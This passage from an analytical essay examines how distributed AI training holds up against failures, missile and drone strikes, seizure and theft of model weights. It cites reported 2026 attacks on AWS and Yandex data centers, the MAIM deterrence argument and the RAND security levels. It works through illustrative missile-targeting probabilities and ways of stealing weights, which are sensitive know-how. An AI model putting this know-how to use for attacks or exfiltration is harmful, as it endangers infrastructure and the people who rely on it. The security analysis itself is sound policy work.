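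As a rule of thumb, a system with M replicas has about the same goodput as a single elastic cluster with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight replicas totalling 1.2 million chips match one cluster of 150,000. If this also holds for larger systems, Epoch AI's hypothetical ten-gigawatt run, with 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites, would have a goodput of a little under 88 percent. However, the simulation's failure rate and chip counts are arbitrary, so it is better evidence of how the methods compare than of what a real cluster would achieve.

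The failures did little harm to the models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight replicas and the failures expected among 1.2 million chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures. The largest model in the quality comparison, with nine billion parameters, scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training, but neither of those runs included failures.

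Benchmark averages could easily hide a penalty like the roughly 1 percent increase in loss that Charles and colleagues measured with eight replicas. Even with ordinary training, the five-billion-parameter model's image score varied between 58.5 and 59.4 across runs with different failure rates. Adding replicas may also reduce quality somewhat. Under the same simulated failures, a two-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas scored 1.5 points lower on both text and images than one with eight.

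Google also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get from existing connections. The run was about as fast as one with all eight replicas in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as one using conventional synchronization over the same kind of link. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with conventional training somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth for it.

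### Random failures and chosen targets

In the simulation, failures were random, and each removed a small group of chips that later came back. An attacker would choose its targets, and a strike could remove a whole site for months. The attacker could also hit several sites on the same night, starting with the most valuable.

*On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962) explains that adding spare elements can improve reliability exponentially, but only if their failures are close to statistically independent. If ten sites each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same power line, which an attacker will look for, the chance can be as high as 10 percent.

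For an owner who mainly fears attack, Decoupled DiLoCo is also a smaller improvement than the gap between 58 and 88 percent suggests. That gap comes from stopping every 26 seconds or so, whereas the destruction of one of ten sites in an elastic run would probably stop the other nine for only a minute or two. With either method, the run loses a tenth of its capacity. With eight equal sites, the permanent loss of one removes an eighth of capacity, about as much as all the random failures did in the simulation with 1.2 million chips.

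Networks that keep working after losing some of their parts are an old idea. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), a study for the RAND Corporation, compared centralized and distributed communications networks under enemy attack. Baran simulated a grid of 324 stations and counted a station as surviving only if it was undamaged and still connected to the largest group of survivors. With about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect the stations, even very heavy attacks cut off few of the undamaged ones. Past a certain level of destruction, though, the network quickly broke into disconnected groups.

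Baran's network needed flexible routing as well as links. Its stations could choose any route that still existed after the attack. When he instead gave each pair of stations three routes fixed in advance, communication got markedly worse even if the stations and links were only slightly unreliable. A quorum gives a training run similar flexibility, because the synchronizer chooses the participants in each exchange after determining which are still available.

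Decoupled DiLoCo has a central control point, the synchronizer, whereas Baran's design had none because the stations worked out the routes themselves. The synchronizer has one part for each replica, which is assumed to keep running when the replica's chips fail. That assumption is sensible for broken chips, but poor for a bombed building if the part and the chips are both in it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues count on ordinary processors being very reliable, and none of their tests removes the synchronizer.

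Losing the synchronizer would probably not stop the run at once. Replicas never wait for it, so they would go on training separately and drift apart until engineers started a new one. The replacement could take its parameters from a surviving replica, but the outer optimizer's running totals would have to come from a checkpoint or start again from zero. A standby copy at another site would avoid most of this trouble and cost very little, because the synchronizer does only simple arithmetic and needs no AI chips.

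### One campus or ten sites

A simple model can show how much *dispersal* (spreading the same total compute over more sites, farther apart) helps against an attack. The numbers here and in the rest of this section are illustrative, not estimates of any real attack.

An attacker has five missiles, and each one disables the site it is aimed at with a probability of 0.5. If all the compute is on one campus, it survives only if all five fail:

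0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

If the same compute is spread equally over ten sites, the attacker can fire one missile at each of five. On average, half of those five survive, which leaves 7.5 sites, or 75 percent of capacity. Even if all five missiles destroy their targets, half the capacity remains.

How much this helps a training run depends on how many sites it can do without:

| Sites the run needs | Chance that enough survive |
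|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 97% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 9 | 19% |
| 10 | 3% |

If the run needs all ten sites, its chance of avoiding harm is 3 percent, no better than on one campus. Reliability engineers call this a *series* system, and they call one that works as long as any part remains a *parallel* system. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken 2007) analyzes how a defender and an attacker behave in both cases. A run can be a series system because of how the model is split, for example if each site holds different layers and there are no spare chips to load them onto. It can also be one because it can meet its deadline only with every chip working.

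A run in series still has its checkpoints, so losing a site delays training but doesn't destroy the model. The owner is also better off than after a successful attack on a single campus, because most of the chips still work and can train a smaller model, or the same model more slowly.

Dispersal helps most if the attacker wants to stop the work altogether. The attacker needs four missiles to have at least a 90 percent chance of disabling the campus. It needs seven per site, or 70 in total, to have the same chance of disabling all ten sites. Many of those 70 would hit sites that earlier missiles had already disabled. An attacker that could inspect the damage after every shot would need about 20 missiles on average for the ten sites, compared with two for the campus.

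### Dispersal or hardening

So far, every site has been equally easy to disable. But the owner of a single campus can spend everything on *hardening*, making that one site harder to damage, while the owner of ten has to divide the money. Suppose the total protection budget is 9 units and a missile disables a site with probability

1 ÷ (1 + dᵐ)

where d is the protection at that site and m describes the returns to protection. The odds of surviving a hit are dᵐ to 1, so doubling the protection doubles them if m is 1 and quadruples them if m is 2.

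With m at 1, each missile has a 10 percent chance of disabling the campus, so the campus survives all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Each of the ten dispersed sites has only 0.9 units of protection, and a missile aimed at one has a 53 percent chance of disabling it. The five missiles hit at most half the sites, so on average 74 percent of the dispersed capacity remains, compared with 59 percent for the campus.

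When m is 2, each missile has only a 1.2 percent chance of destroying the campus, which has a 94 percent chance of surviving the whole attack. The ten sites do slightly worse than before and keep 72 percent on average, so dispersal is the worse option in this case.

The same calculation for other numbers of sites, with the missiles spread as evenly as possible, gives these results:

| Sites | Protection per site | Average capacity left, m = 1 | Average capacity left, m = 2 |
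|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 59% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 61% | 89% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 64% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 74% | 72% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 83% | 79% |
| 40 | 0.225 | 90% | 88% |

When protection has increasing returns, moderate dispersal is the worst choice, because each site is poorly protected and the attacker still has enough missiles to hit a large share of them. With many more sites, protection hardly matters, because five missiles can't do much damage even if they all work. In this example, dispersal beats the hardened campus again only with 84 or more sites, far more than the 23 in Epoch AI's design.

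The averages don't show how the risks differ. The campus survives completely or not at all, while the ten sites always keep at least half their capacity. An owner who cannot accept losing everything might prefer the ten sites even when m is 2. An owner who needs all ten for one run would not, because the chance of keeping them all is about 2 percent for either value of m.

The more realistic value depends on the kind of protection. Air defense probably has increasing returns at first, since a tenth of a missile battery protects nothing and a whole one may cover an entire campus. The advantage of concentration is probably smaller for blast walls, which can be bought in small amounts.

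Kjell Hausken and Gregory Levitin have studied this trade-off in a series of papers. In their models, a defender divides a budget between separating the parts of a system and protecting them, and an attacker responds. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, call the counterpart of m the *contest intensity*, and allow separation to raise or lower it. They also distinguish two measures of damage. The probability that a system can't meet demand suits a training run with a fixed requirement, while the amount of demand that goes unmet suits a company that can use any surviving chips.

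These models make an important assumption, that the attacker can divide its effort freely, which missiles don't allow. In their usual version, the probability of losing a site is aᵐ ÷ (aᵐ + dᵐ), where a is the effort against the site and d is its protection. If the attacker has a total effort of 5 and the defender has the same 9 units of protection, then with m at 1 the campus survives with a probability of 9 ÷ 14, or 64 percent. If both sides divide their effort equally among ten sites, the average capacity left is also 64 percent. With m at 2, the campus keeps 76 percent of its capacity on average, but an attacker that concentrates on six of the ten sites can reduce the average across all ten to 72 percent.

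Dispersal won the earlier comparison with m = 1 only because a missile can't be divided among sites. A missile that could have threatened the entire campus now threatens only a tenth of the compute. An attacker with many cheap drones is closer to the freely divisible case, so dispersal raises the average less.

*Protection vs. separation in parallel non-homogeneous systems* (Hausken and Levitin, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms. Without resource constraints, separation isn't worthwhile if the unit cost of protection is the same for every element and the unit cost of attack is too. It can be worthwhile if it makes enough elements cheaper to defend, especially the most productive ones, or if there are many elements of the same type. A small site in an ordinary industrial building might meet the first condition, because it would be hard to pick out and would need little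 other protection.

The owner could also protect some sites and leave the rest open. *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010) models an attack in which both sides choose how many elements to defend or attack. In the example with ten sites, giving all the protection to five of them is a mistake if the attacker can see which ones. The attacker will aim its five missiles at the other five sites and disable them all, leaving 50 percent of capacity instead of more than 70.

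The owner could instead spend the money on spare sites. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) compares adding elements with better protecting the existing ones. In the earlier example, where missiles work half the time and a run needs ten sites, three spares raise the chance of having enough sites after the attack from 3 to 81 percent, and with five the run is certain to have enough. At the price of Colossus 2, a site with a tenth of that campus's power would cost about $3.6 billion, so five spares would cost about $18 billion. In peacetime the spares could serve users or run experiments, which the owner could interrupt if the training run needed the chips.

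Spares also help against ordinary breakdowns. Levitin and Hausken's *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts* distinguishes protection against both accidents and attacks from protection against only one of them. A blast wall doesn't help when a chip or transformer fails, but a spare site can take over after either of those failures or after a missile strike.

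## What attacks on data centers and dispersed industry have shown

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain without hitting it directly. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host American bases. According to Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, the strikes in the Emirates were the first deliberate wartime attack on data centers of that size, though it is unclear whether Iran was also aiming at the Bahrain site.

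All three were cloud sites, which store data and run software for banks, ride-hailing apps and other businesses. None was a training campus, but the attacks on them are the best evidence so far of how long a bombed data center stays out of service and what its users do in the meantime.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings, interrupted power and, in some places, led to firefighting that caused water damage. A server that survives an explosion can therefore still be unusable for months.

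After the first strike, AWS began advising customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Most had done so by April, when further disruption took the whole Bahrain region offline. In July, Iran announced another attack on Amazon's infrastructure there. Thanh Niên's *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI* reports that satellite images confirmed damage at two Amazon data centers. Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

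On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE region. It was still working on the rest of the UAE region and gave no date for restoring normal service in either country, promising only an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Delo reports that AWS has not charged for services in the affected areas since the strikes. The July attack came before AWS's final assessment, so the March drones may not have caused all the permanent damage in Bahrain.

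Many AWS customers had backups elsewhere, much as a developer can keep checkpoints at another site. The customers could also rent replacement servers, because an ordinary company needs only a tiny part of a cloud provider's capacity. But a developer that lost a gigawatt campus would struggle to rent another. Six and a half months is also about twice as long as the 100-day training runs in Epoch AI's calculations.

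### Why separate zones were not enough

Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into *availability zones*. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from the other zones that a fire, flood or power cut should affect only one zone. AWS keeps a region's zones within about 100 kilometers of one another. A signal covers that distance in half a millisecond, so a database can save every change in two zones before confirming it to the user.

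A common arrangement keeps a copy of the data in each of three zones and accepts a change once two of them have recorded it. The service then survives the loss of any one zone, but not of two. If each zone is down 1 percent of the time and the zones fail independently, at least two of the three are down together about

3 × 0.01² ≈ 0.03 percent

of the time, or less than three hours a year.

AWS has three availability zones in Bahrain. One failed in March and a second in April. The failures weren't independent, because both zones belonged to one American company and were in a small country within range of the same enemy. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The war affected all three AWS zones in the UAE.

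The separation did give customers in Bahrain time to move their data, because the two failures were several weeks apart. If both zones had failed on the same day, anyone without a backup abroad could not have made one.

The Ukrainian web hosting company MiroHost had planned for war rather than accidents and did much better. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed its Kyiv data center, but only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Those sites were farther from Kyiv than AWS's zones are from one another, and they were in NATO countries, which Russia has much stronger reasons not to bomb.

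### Strikes on sites that train AI

MiroHost was one of at least eight Ukrainian companies whose data centers came under attack from 23 September on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. In October, Ukraine hit back at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a cloud business and the language model YandexGPT.

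The first strike started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo on 8 October and stopped all work there, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Yandex advised its cloud customers to use other zones. A day later, a second strike disabled several modules of Yandex's data center in Kaluga. A third strike shut down its Vladimir data center on the night of 11 October, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports.

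Within four days, Yandex lost all or part of three of its five large data centers. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a person familiar with the company's systems, who said that Yandex can cope with losing one site, but that losing two causes serious problems and losing three endangers its core services.

The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that by 10 November, about a month after the strikes, Yandex had restored access to around 97 percent of the affected cloud data, and that the rest was permanently lost.

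Unlike the Amazon sites, two of these data centers also trained AI models. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers and Vladimir the third. In an early report, Tom's Hardware judged that the machines at Sasovo were unlikely to have survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published on 16 October, predicted that the strikes would set back Russian AI, because the supercomputers use American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace.

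Ten days later, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has reasons to play down the damage, and no outsider appears to have checked its claims. But even by its account, the machines were still offline, so the strikes had interrupted training for more than two weeks without destroying any of them.

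Moving these machines was possible only because they are small. The largest, Chervonenkis, runs at 21.5 petaflops on a standard test of scientific computing. An A100 chip has a top speed of 19.5 teraflops in that kind of arithmetic, which suggests that Chervonenkis has between one and two thousand chips, few enough for a convoy of trucks to carry. Colossus 2 has the computing power of almost 1.5 million newer, faster chips, and its owner would also have to find a gigawatt of power and cooling at the new site.

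Later in October, Ukraine hit a data center being built by Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. As far as is publicly known, nobody has attacked a training campus anywhere near the size of the American ones.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that in October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The October threat matters more to an owner whose chips are spread out, because distant sites can't work together without cables.

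### Moving apart and underground

The attacks have already changed at least one very large project. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus that was to cover 26 square kilometers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September, cites six people familiar with the matter, four of whom said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains.

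G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final decision or what the changes would cost.

The revised plan would still leave a fifth of the five gigawatts at a single site near an air base that Iran has attacked, because the first phase is to stay where it is, with some added protection. The remaining sites would all be in a country smaller than Portugal. Spreading them out would force an attacker to use more weapons, but it wouldn't put any of them out of range.

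Investors may also go elsewhere. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was expected to take about a fifth of the campus but had still not signed a lease by September. The delay may have other causes, since OpenAI announced its part in the project in May 2025, long before the war.

The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground and that Russian companies are discussing data centers in countries that Moscow considers friendly. It also reports that in August President Putin gave the state the power to take over critical infrastructure that is poorly protected against drones. Owners in Russia can now lose a poorly protected site to their own government as well as to drones, and those who move abroad to escape the drones come under another government's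 power.

Cost favors the attacker in all of these cases. Thanh Niên, drawing partly on the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, puts the price of a drone at tens of thousands of dollars and the value of a large data center at billions. A drone can be worth its price even if it does far less than a billion dollars in damage, and the defender has to protect every site in range.

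### Threatening data centers to prevent AI dominance

Iran and Ukraine struck data centers to hurt an enemy's economy and to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a different purpose: stopping a rival from building an AI so powerful that it could dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

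1. A state that was far ahead in AI could disarm or coerce its rivals. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger.
2. Its rivals would therefore see a bid for such a lead as a threat to their survival, and would not wait to find out how it ended.
3. They could sabotage the project, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.
4. Every state knows this, so none has much reason to make the attempt.

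They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. The sabotage could begin with spying and insiders who quietly spoil a training run, escalate to cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and end with missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. This makes the threat of attack more credible, since a state would hesitate less before carrying it out. The stability of the arrangement therefore depends on the data centers remaining vulnerable.

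That is where dispersal and hardening come in. Suppose a state would gain G if its bid for dominance succeeded and lose L if sabotage stopped it, and sabotage works with probability p. The threat deters the state only if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from success is ten times the loss from failure, p has to be above 91 percent for the threat to deter. In the previous section's five-missile example, the attacker had a 97 percent chance of disabling a single campus, which would be enough. With ten equal sites and a run that needs only six, the chance of stopping the run was 3 percent, which is too low to deter. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show that the threat depends heavily on whether the run can continue at the surviving sites.

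The list of methods in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offers a partial answer, because dispersal protects against missiles much better than against spies, insiders or malicious software. A company with 23 sites still has one research staff, one body of training code and often one system for installing updates, so one well-placed insider can spoil the work at every site. Using more sites may make sabotage easier, because more people have access.

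Saboteurs also have time to act, because an owner needs years to build a network of sites or dig a bunker, and rivals can usually watch the construction. If they fear that the project will soon be out of reach, they can act before it is finished. The threat of sabotage therefore stays credible, but this also makes MAIM more dangerous. A state that starts to protect its data centers gives its rivals a reason to attack sooner, so even a purely defensive measure could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

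Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, raises broader doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival's progress in AI is gradual and hard to see, so nobody can be sure when to sabotage it. Sabotage might also only delay a project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the strategy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue partly that the alternatives are weak, since an open race for dominance would invite sabotage anyway and an agreement to halt AI development would be hard to verify.

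A delay may be enough for a rival that can use the time to catch up or negotiate. If a training run were spread evenly across ten sites, losing four would cut it to 60 percent of its speed, so 60 remaining days of work would take 100. Whether the extra 40 days matter depends on how close the race is, but they aren't much to a rival that considers the project a threat to its survival.

The attacks of 2026 support part of the argument by showing that governments at war will strike data centers and that cheap weapons can disable them. They provide little evidence about whether the threat of attack would stop a bid for AI dominance. Neither Amazon's Gulf sites nor Yandex's sites were part of such a bid, and all the attacks took place in wars already under way. Bombing a campus in the United States or China in peacetime would mean attacking a nuclear power, a far greater risk than Iran or Ukraine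 took by adding data centers to their targets.

The UAE government has so far responded to the threat by planning for dispersal rather than giving up the project. If other owners do the same, data centers will gradually become harder to threaten.

### German aircraft production in 1944

Germany had to disperse its aircraft industry under attack during the Second World War. In the last week of February 1944, American and British bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on its aircraft factories. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, published in 1945, the raids damaged or destroyed 75 percent of the buildings in plants that made 90 percent of Germany's aircraft.

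Production recovered within weeks. The German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January, and the number kept rising. The Survey gives a total of 39,807 for 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before heavy bombing of the factories began. Machine tools withstood bombing much better than the buildings around them, and workers could often dig them out and set them up elsewhere. German planners split 27 main production complexes into 729 smaller plants, some in mines and tunnels.

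Dispersal was only one reason German aircraft production rose despite the raids. The factories had a lot of unused capacity before the bombing, and a new organization under the armaments minister, Albert Speer, cut the number of aircraft types. Germany also switched from bombers to fighters, which take less material and labor, so the number of aircraft grew faster than the amount of manufacturing. Without dispersal, though, the Allies could have kept bombing the same few complexes.

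The small plants were less efficient. They needed duplicate tools and more supervisors, and a wing made in one town had to travel to an assembly line in another. The industry therefore depended on the railways just as the Allies began to concentrate their attacks on them. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week of August 1944, 550,000 in the week before Christmas, and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. After traffic had fallen by three quarters, the number of surviving workshops mattered much less.

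The German air force also ran short of fuel. Allied bombing of the plants that made gasoline from coal cut their output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. Germany had dispersed its aircraft factories, but its air force still depended on a few dozen fuel plants, so it could hardly fly the thousands of new fighters those factories built.

A training run depends less on its links than an aircraft industry does. Engineers can cut the data exchanged between sites by a factor of several hundred, which isn't possible with shipments of aircraft parts, and replicas can keep training for a while if a cable fails. If another route exists, data can switch to it within milliseconds. So losing some cables would hurt a run that uses the newer methods much less than losing railways hurt Germany. A run that synchronizes after every batch over dedicated fiber would be more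 vulnerable.

The fuel shortage has a closer parallel in dispersed data centers, which may draw power from the same grid or gas pipelines and all need chips and spare parts from a handful of companies. If the strikes had destroyed Yandex's supercomputers, for example, sanctions would have kept the company from buying the same chips again, no matter how many safe buildings it had.

### Iraq after Osirak

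On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to produce plutonium for bombs. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources and interviews with former scientists to conclude that the attack had mixed effects.

Before the strike, Iraq had no organized program to build a bomb. Its nuclear work lacked direction, and the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material while French technicians and international inspectors were present. After the strike, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons program with far more money and staff. According to Dan Reiter, another political scientist, the number of scientists grew from about 400 to 7,000.

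But after the attack destroyed the reactor, the scientists also had to turn to enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult for them. The program was badly run, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have got there sooner with the reactor, or whether it would have tried at all.

The new program was also much harder to find. At the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. After the war, United Nations inspectors found more than 20, including 16 they considered main facilities, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). With access to the sites, the inspectors then dismantled the program, which six weeks of bombing had not done.

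A government that lost an AI campus might react as Saddam did, by spending more, hiding the next project and refusing inspections. Rebuilding would be technically harder than it was for Iraq, though. Iraq could build much of its enrichment equipment and buy the rest in small lots, but no country can quickly set up its own production of frontier AI chips, so the government would have to use chips it already owned or could smuggle in. A frontier training run also needs hundreds of megawatts, which are harder to hide than a laboratory, though splitting the chips among many smaller sites would make each site less conspicuous.

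## Seizing compute and shutting it down

Inspectors got further than bombers in Iraq because they could enter the sites and decide what happened to the equipment. Anyone who seizes AI compute gets a similar choice, and may want any of four things:

- the buildings and chips
- the authority to run them, meaning the passwords, the encryption keys and the people who use them
- the model's parameters
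- the power to stop the work

Even at a single campus, different companies can control the power supply and the keys to the models. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon owns the campus and could cut the power, but Anthropic presumably holds the keys to its own models.

| What a seizer wants | One campus | Several large sites, one owner | Machines of many owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | One operation against strong guards | One operation per site, perhaps in several countries | Many small seizures that yield little each |
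| Authority to run them | Compel or infiltrate one company | The same | Nobody has it for all the machines |
| Parameters | Copies in one guarded place | A full copy at each site under data parallelism | A full copy or a piece with each participant |
| Power to stop the work | Cut the power or give the owner an order | Give the owner an order | Stop the coordinator, if there is one, or get most participants to leave |

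### Taking the buildings

A campus is easy to surround. Its energy arrives through a few power lines or gas pipes, so an army or police force could shut it down by cutting these, without entering a building. At Colossus 2, the chips are in Tennessee and the gas turbines are in Mississippi, so officials in either state might be able to shut it down.

A campus is also easy to guard. A square site of four square kilometers needs eight kilometers of fence. Ten square sites with the same total area need about 25 kilometers, plus ten sets of gates, cameras and guards.

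*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, based on published cases and interviews with experts. They include an armed break-in and a military takeover, but an intruder may need only a disguise. At a Japanese bank's London office, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded what employees typed. Each additional site has its own cleaners, repair crews and deliveries for the owner to check.

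The rules can also differ from site to site. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a mix of state and sector-specific security rules and calls for a single federal framework.

Guards can keep out thieves, but not an army or the government of the country they work in. Dispersal protects the chips better against either, because seizing one of ten equal sites captures only a tenth of the chips.

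Seizing machines from many owners yields even fewer chips per raid. Seizing the machines of 20 Covenant-72B participants, each with the minimum of eight GPUs, would have yielded 160 chips. However, a single order to a commercial data center company might have covered several participants.

### One company, one set of administrators

Suppose a company trains a model at sites in four countries, and its home government wants to close them all. That government needs the consent of the other three, or it has to mount an operation in each country. If each of the three has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 51 percent.

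But the home government may not need their consent. It can order the company's executives to stop the run, and the administrators who start jobs at every site can also end them. The chips at the foreign sites would still have power but would sit idle. A host government could respond by seizing its local site, which would give it the chips there and perhaps a copy of the model, but not the company's research staff or the other sites.

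A spy can also reach every site through the center. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists hostile states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to AI data centers, and includes sabotage of training runs as well as theft. RAND adds that a company will find it much harder to protect its models if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

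A company can therefore disperse its chips without dispersing control over them, or the reverse. For example, it could keep all its chips on one campus but require several people to approve any sensitive action, as RAND recommends, and employ those people in different countries. If the software enforced this rule, no single government could force the company to release its parameters, but any of those governments could block the work by forbidding one person to approve it.

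### More sites, more copies

Every DiLoCo replica holds the whole model, so a thief who gets into one of ten equal sites has access to all of the parameters but only a tenth of the chips.

As an illustration, if each site had a 2 percent chance per year of having a copy stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 18 percent for ten sites and 37 percent for 23. Real sites share software and staff, so their risks aren't independent, and an owner with more sites may have less money to protect each one.

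RAND warns that attackers can get around otherwise good defenses through additional, less secure copies of a model's weights. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, a measure it includes in the second of its five security levels. A company can do this with archived copies, but a site that trains a full replica needs the weights on its chips.

A model's size makes it somewhat harder to steal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of parameters and that smuggling them out unnoticed is hard. RAND's fourth security level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, which makes smuggling harder still. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which would take about six months to send out at one megabit per second.

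Training across several sites makes such a strict limit impossible, because the sites have to exchange large updates. A 5-gigabit-per-second link, the top speed in Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo, could carry the same model in less than an hour. Replicas that rejoin such a run also routinely receive a full copy of the parameters. Guards and software then have to distinguish theft from ordinary traffic, which is harder than noticing that a terabyte has left a system that normally sends out very little.

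Models that have finished training can run in much more closed systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with one-way data links, fixed software and very limited connections, and argues that it can be built with proven technology. Sites that train a model together, however, need traffic in both directions. *Open Questions*, which accompanies a proposed standard for the fifth and highest security level, lists the security of long-distance networks between protected areas as an unsolved problem.

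Encrypting the links protects data in transit, but the chips have to work with decrypted parameters. *Confidential computing* keeps data in a protected part of the chip that even the machine's administrators can't read. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, though in 2024 it was not yet ready for this use. *Security Architecture*, another part of the proposed standard, notes that the commercial versions aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, which someone who has seized the building and kept the power on is well placed to carry out.

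The fifth level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were between the second level and the third, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. If that estimate was right, a determined state could probably have stolen a frontier model from a single campus, and adding sites would have given it more places to try.

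### A model that no participant holds

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only one *stage* of the model, not a full copy. But in an open network, a thief can join, copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under other names to copy the rest until they have the whole model.

Pluralis claims to have a defense. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, describe a method that keeps changing the stages so that pieces from different times don't fit together. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so that the whole model multiplies by 30. The method works like this:

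1. The first stage picks a random number, say 2, and shares it with the second.
2. The first multiplies its parameter by 2, giving 12. The second divides its own by 2, giving 2.5. Together they still multiply by 30.
3. Both delete the random number.
4. Some time later they repeat this with another number, say 3. The parameters become 36 and 0.83, and the product is still 30.

A thief who copied the first stage after step 2 and the second after step 4 has 12 and 0.83, which multiply to 10 instead of 30. In a real model, the random numbers are large matrices, so the thief has no realistic chance of guessing the missing factor.

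To steal a working model, the thief now needs all the stages at almost the same time. Long and colleagues approximate the chance of this as

(T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

where T is the number of changes made so far, p is the thief's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. With 32 stages, ten copies of each and three of the 320 machines, a thief would have less than a one in a trillion chance over 100 days, if the stages changed every 30 seconds.

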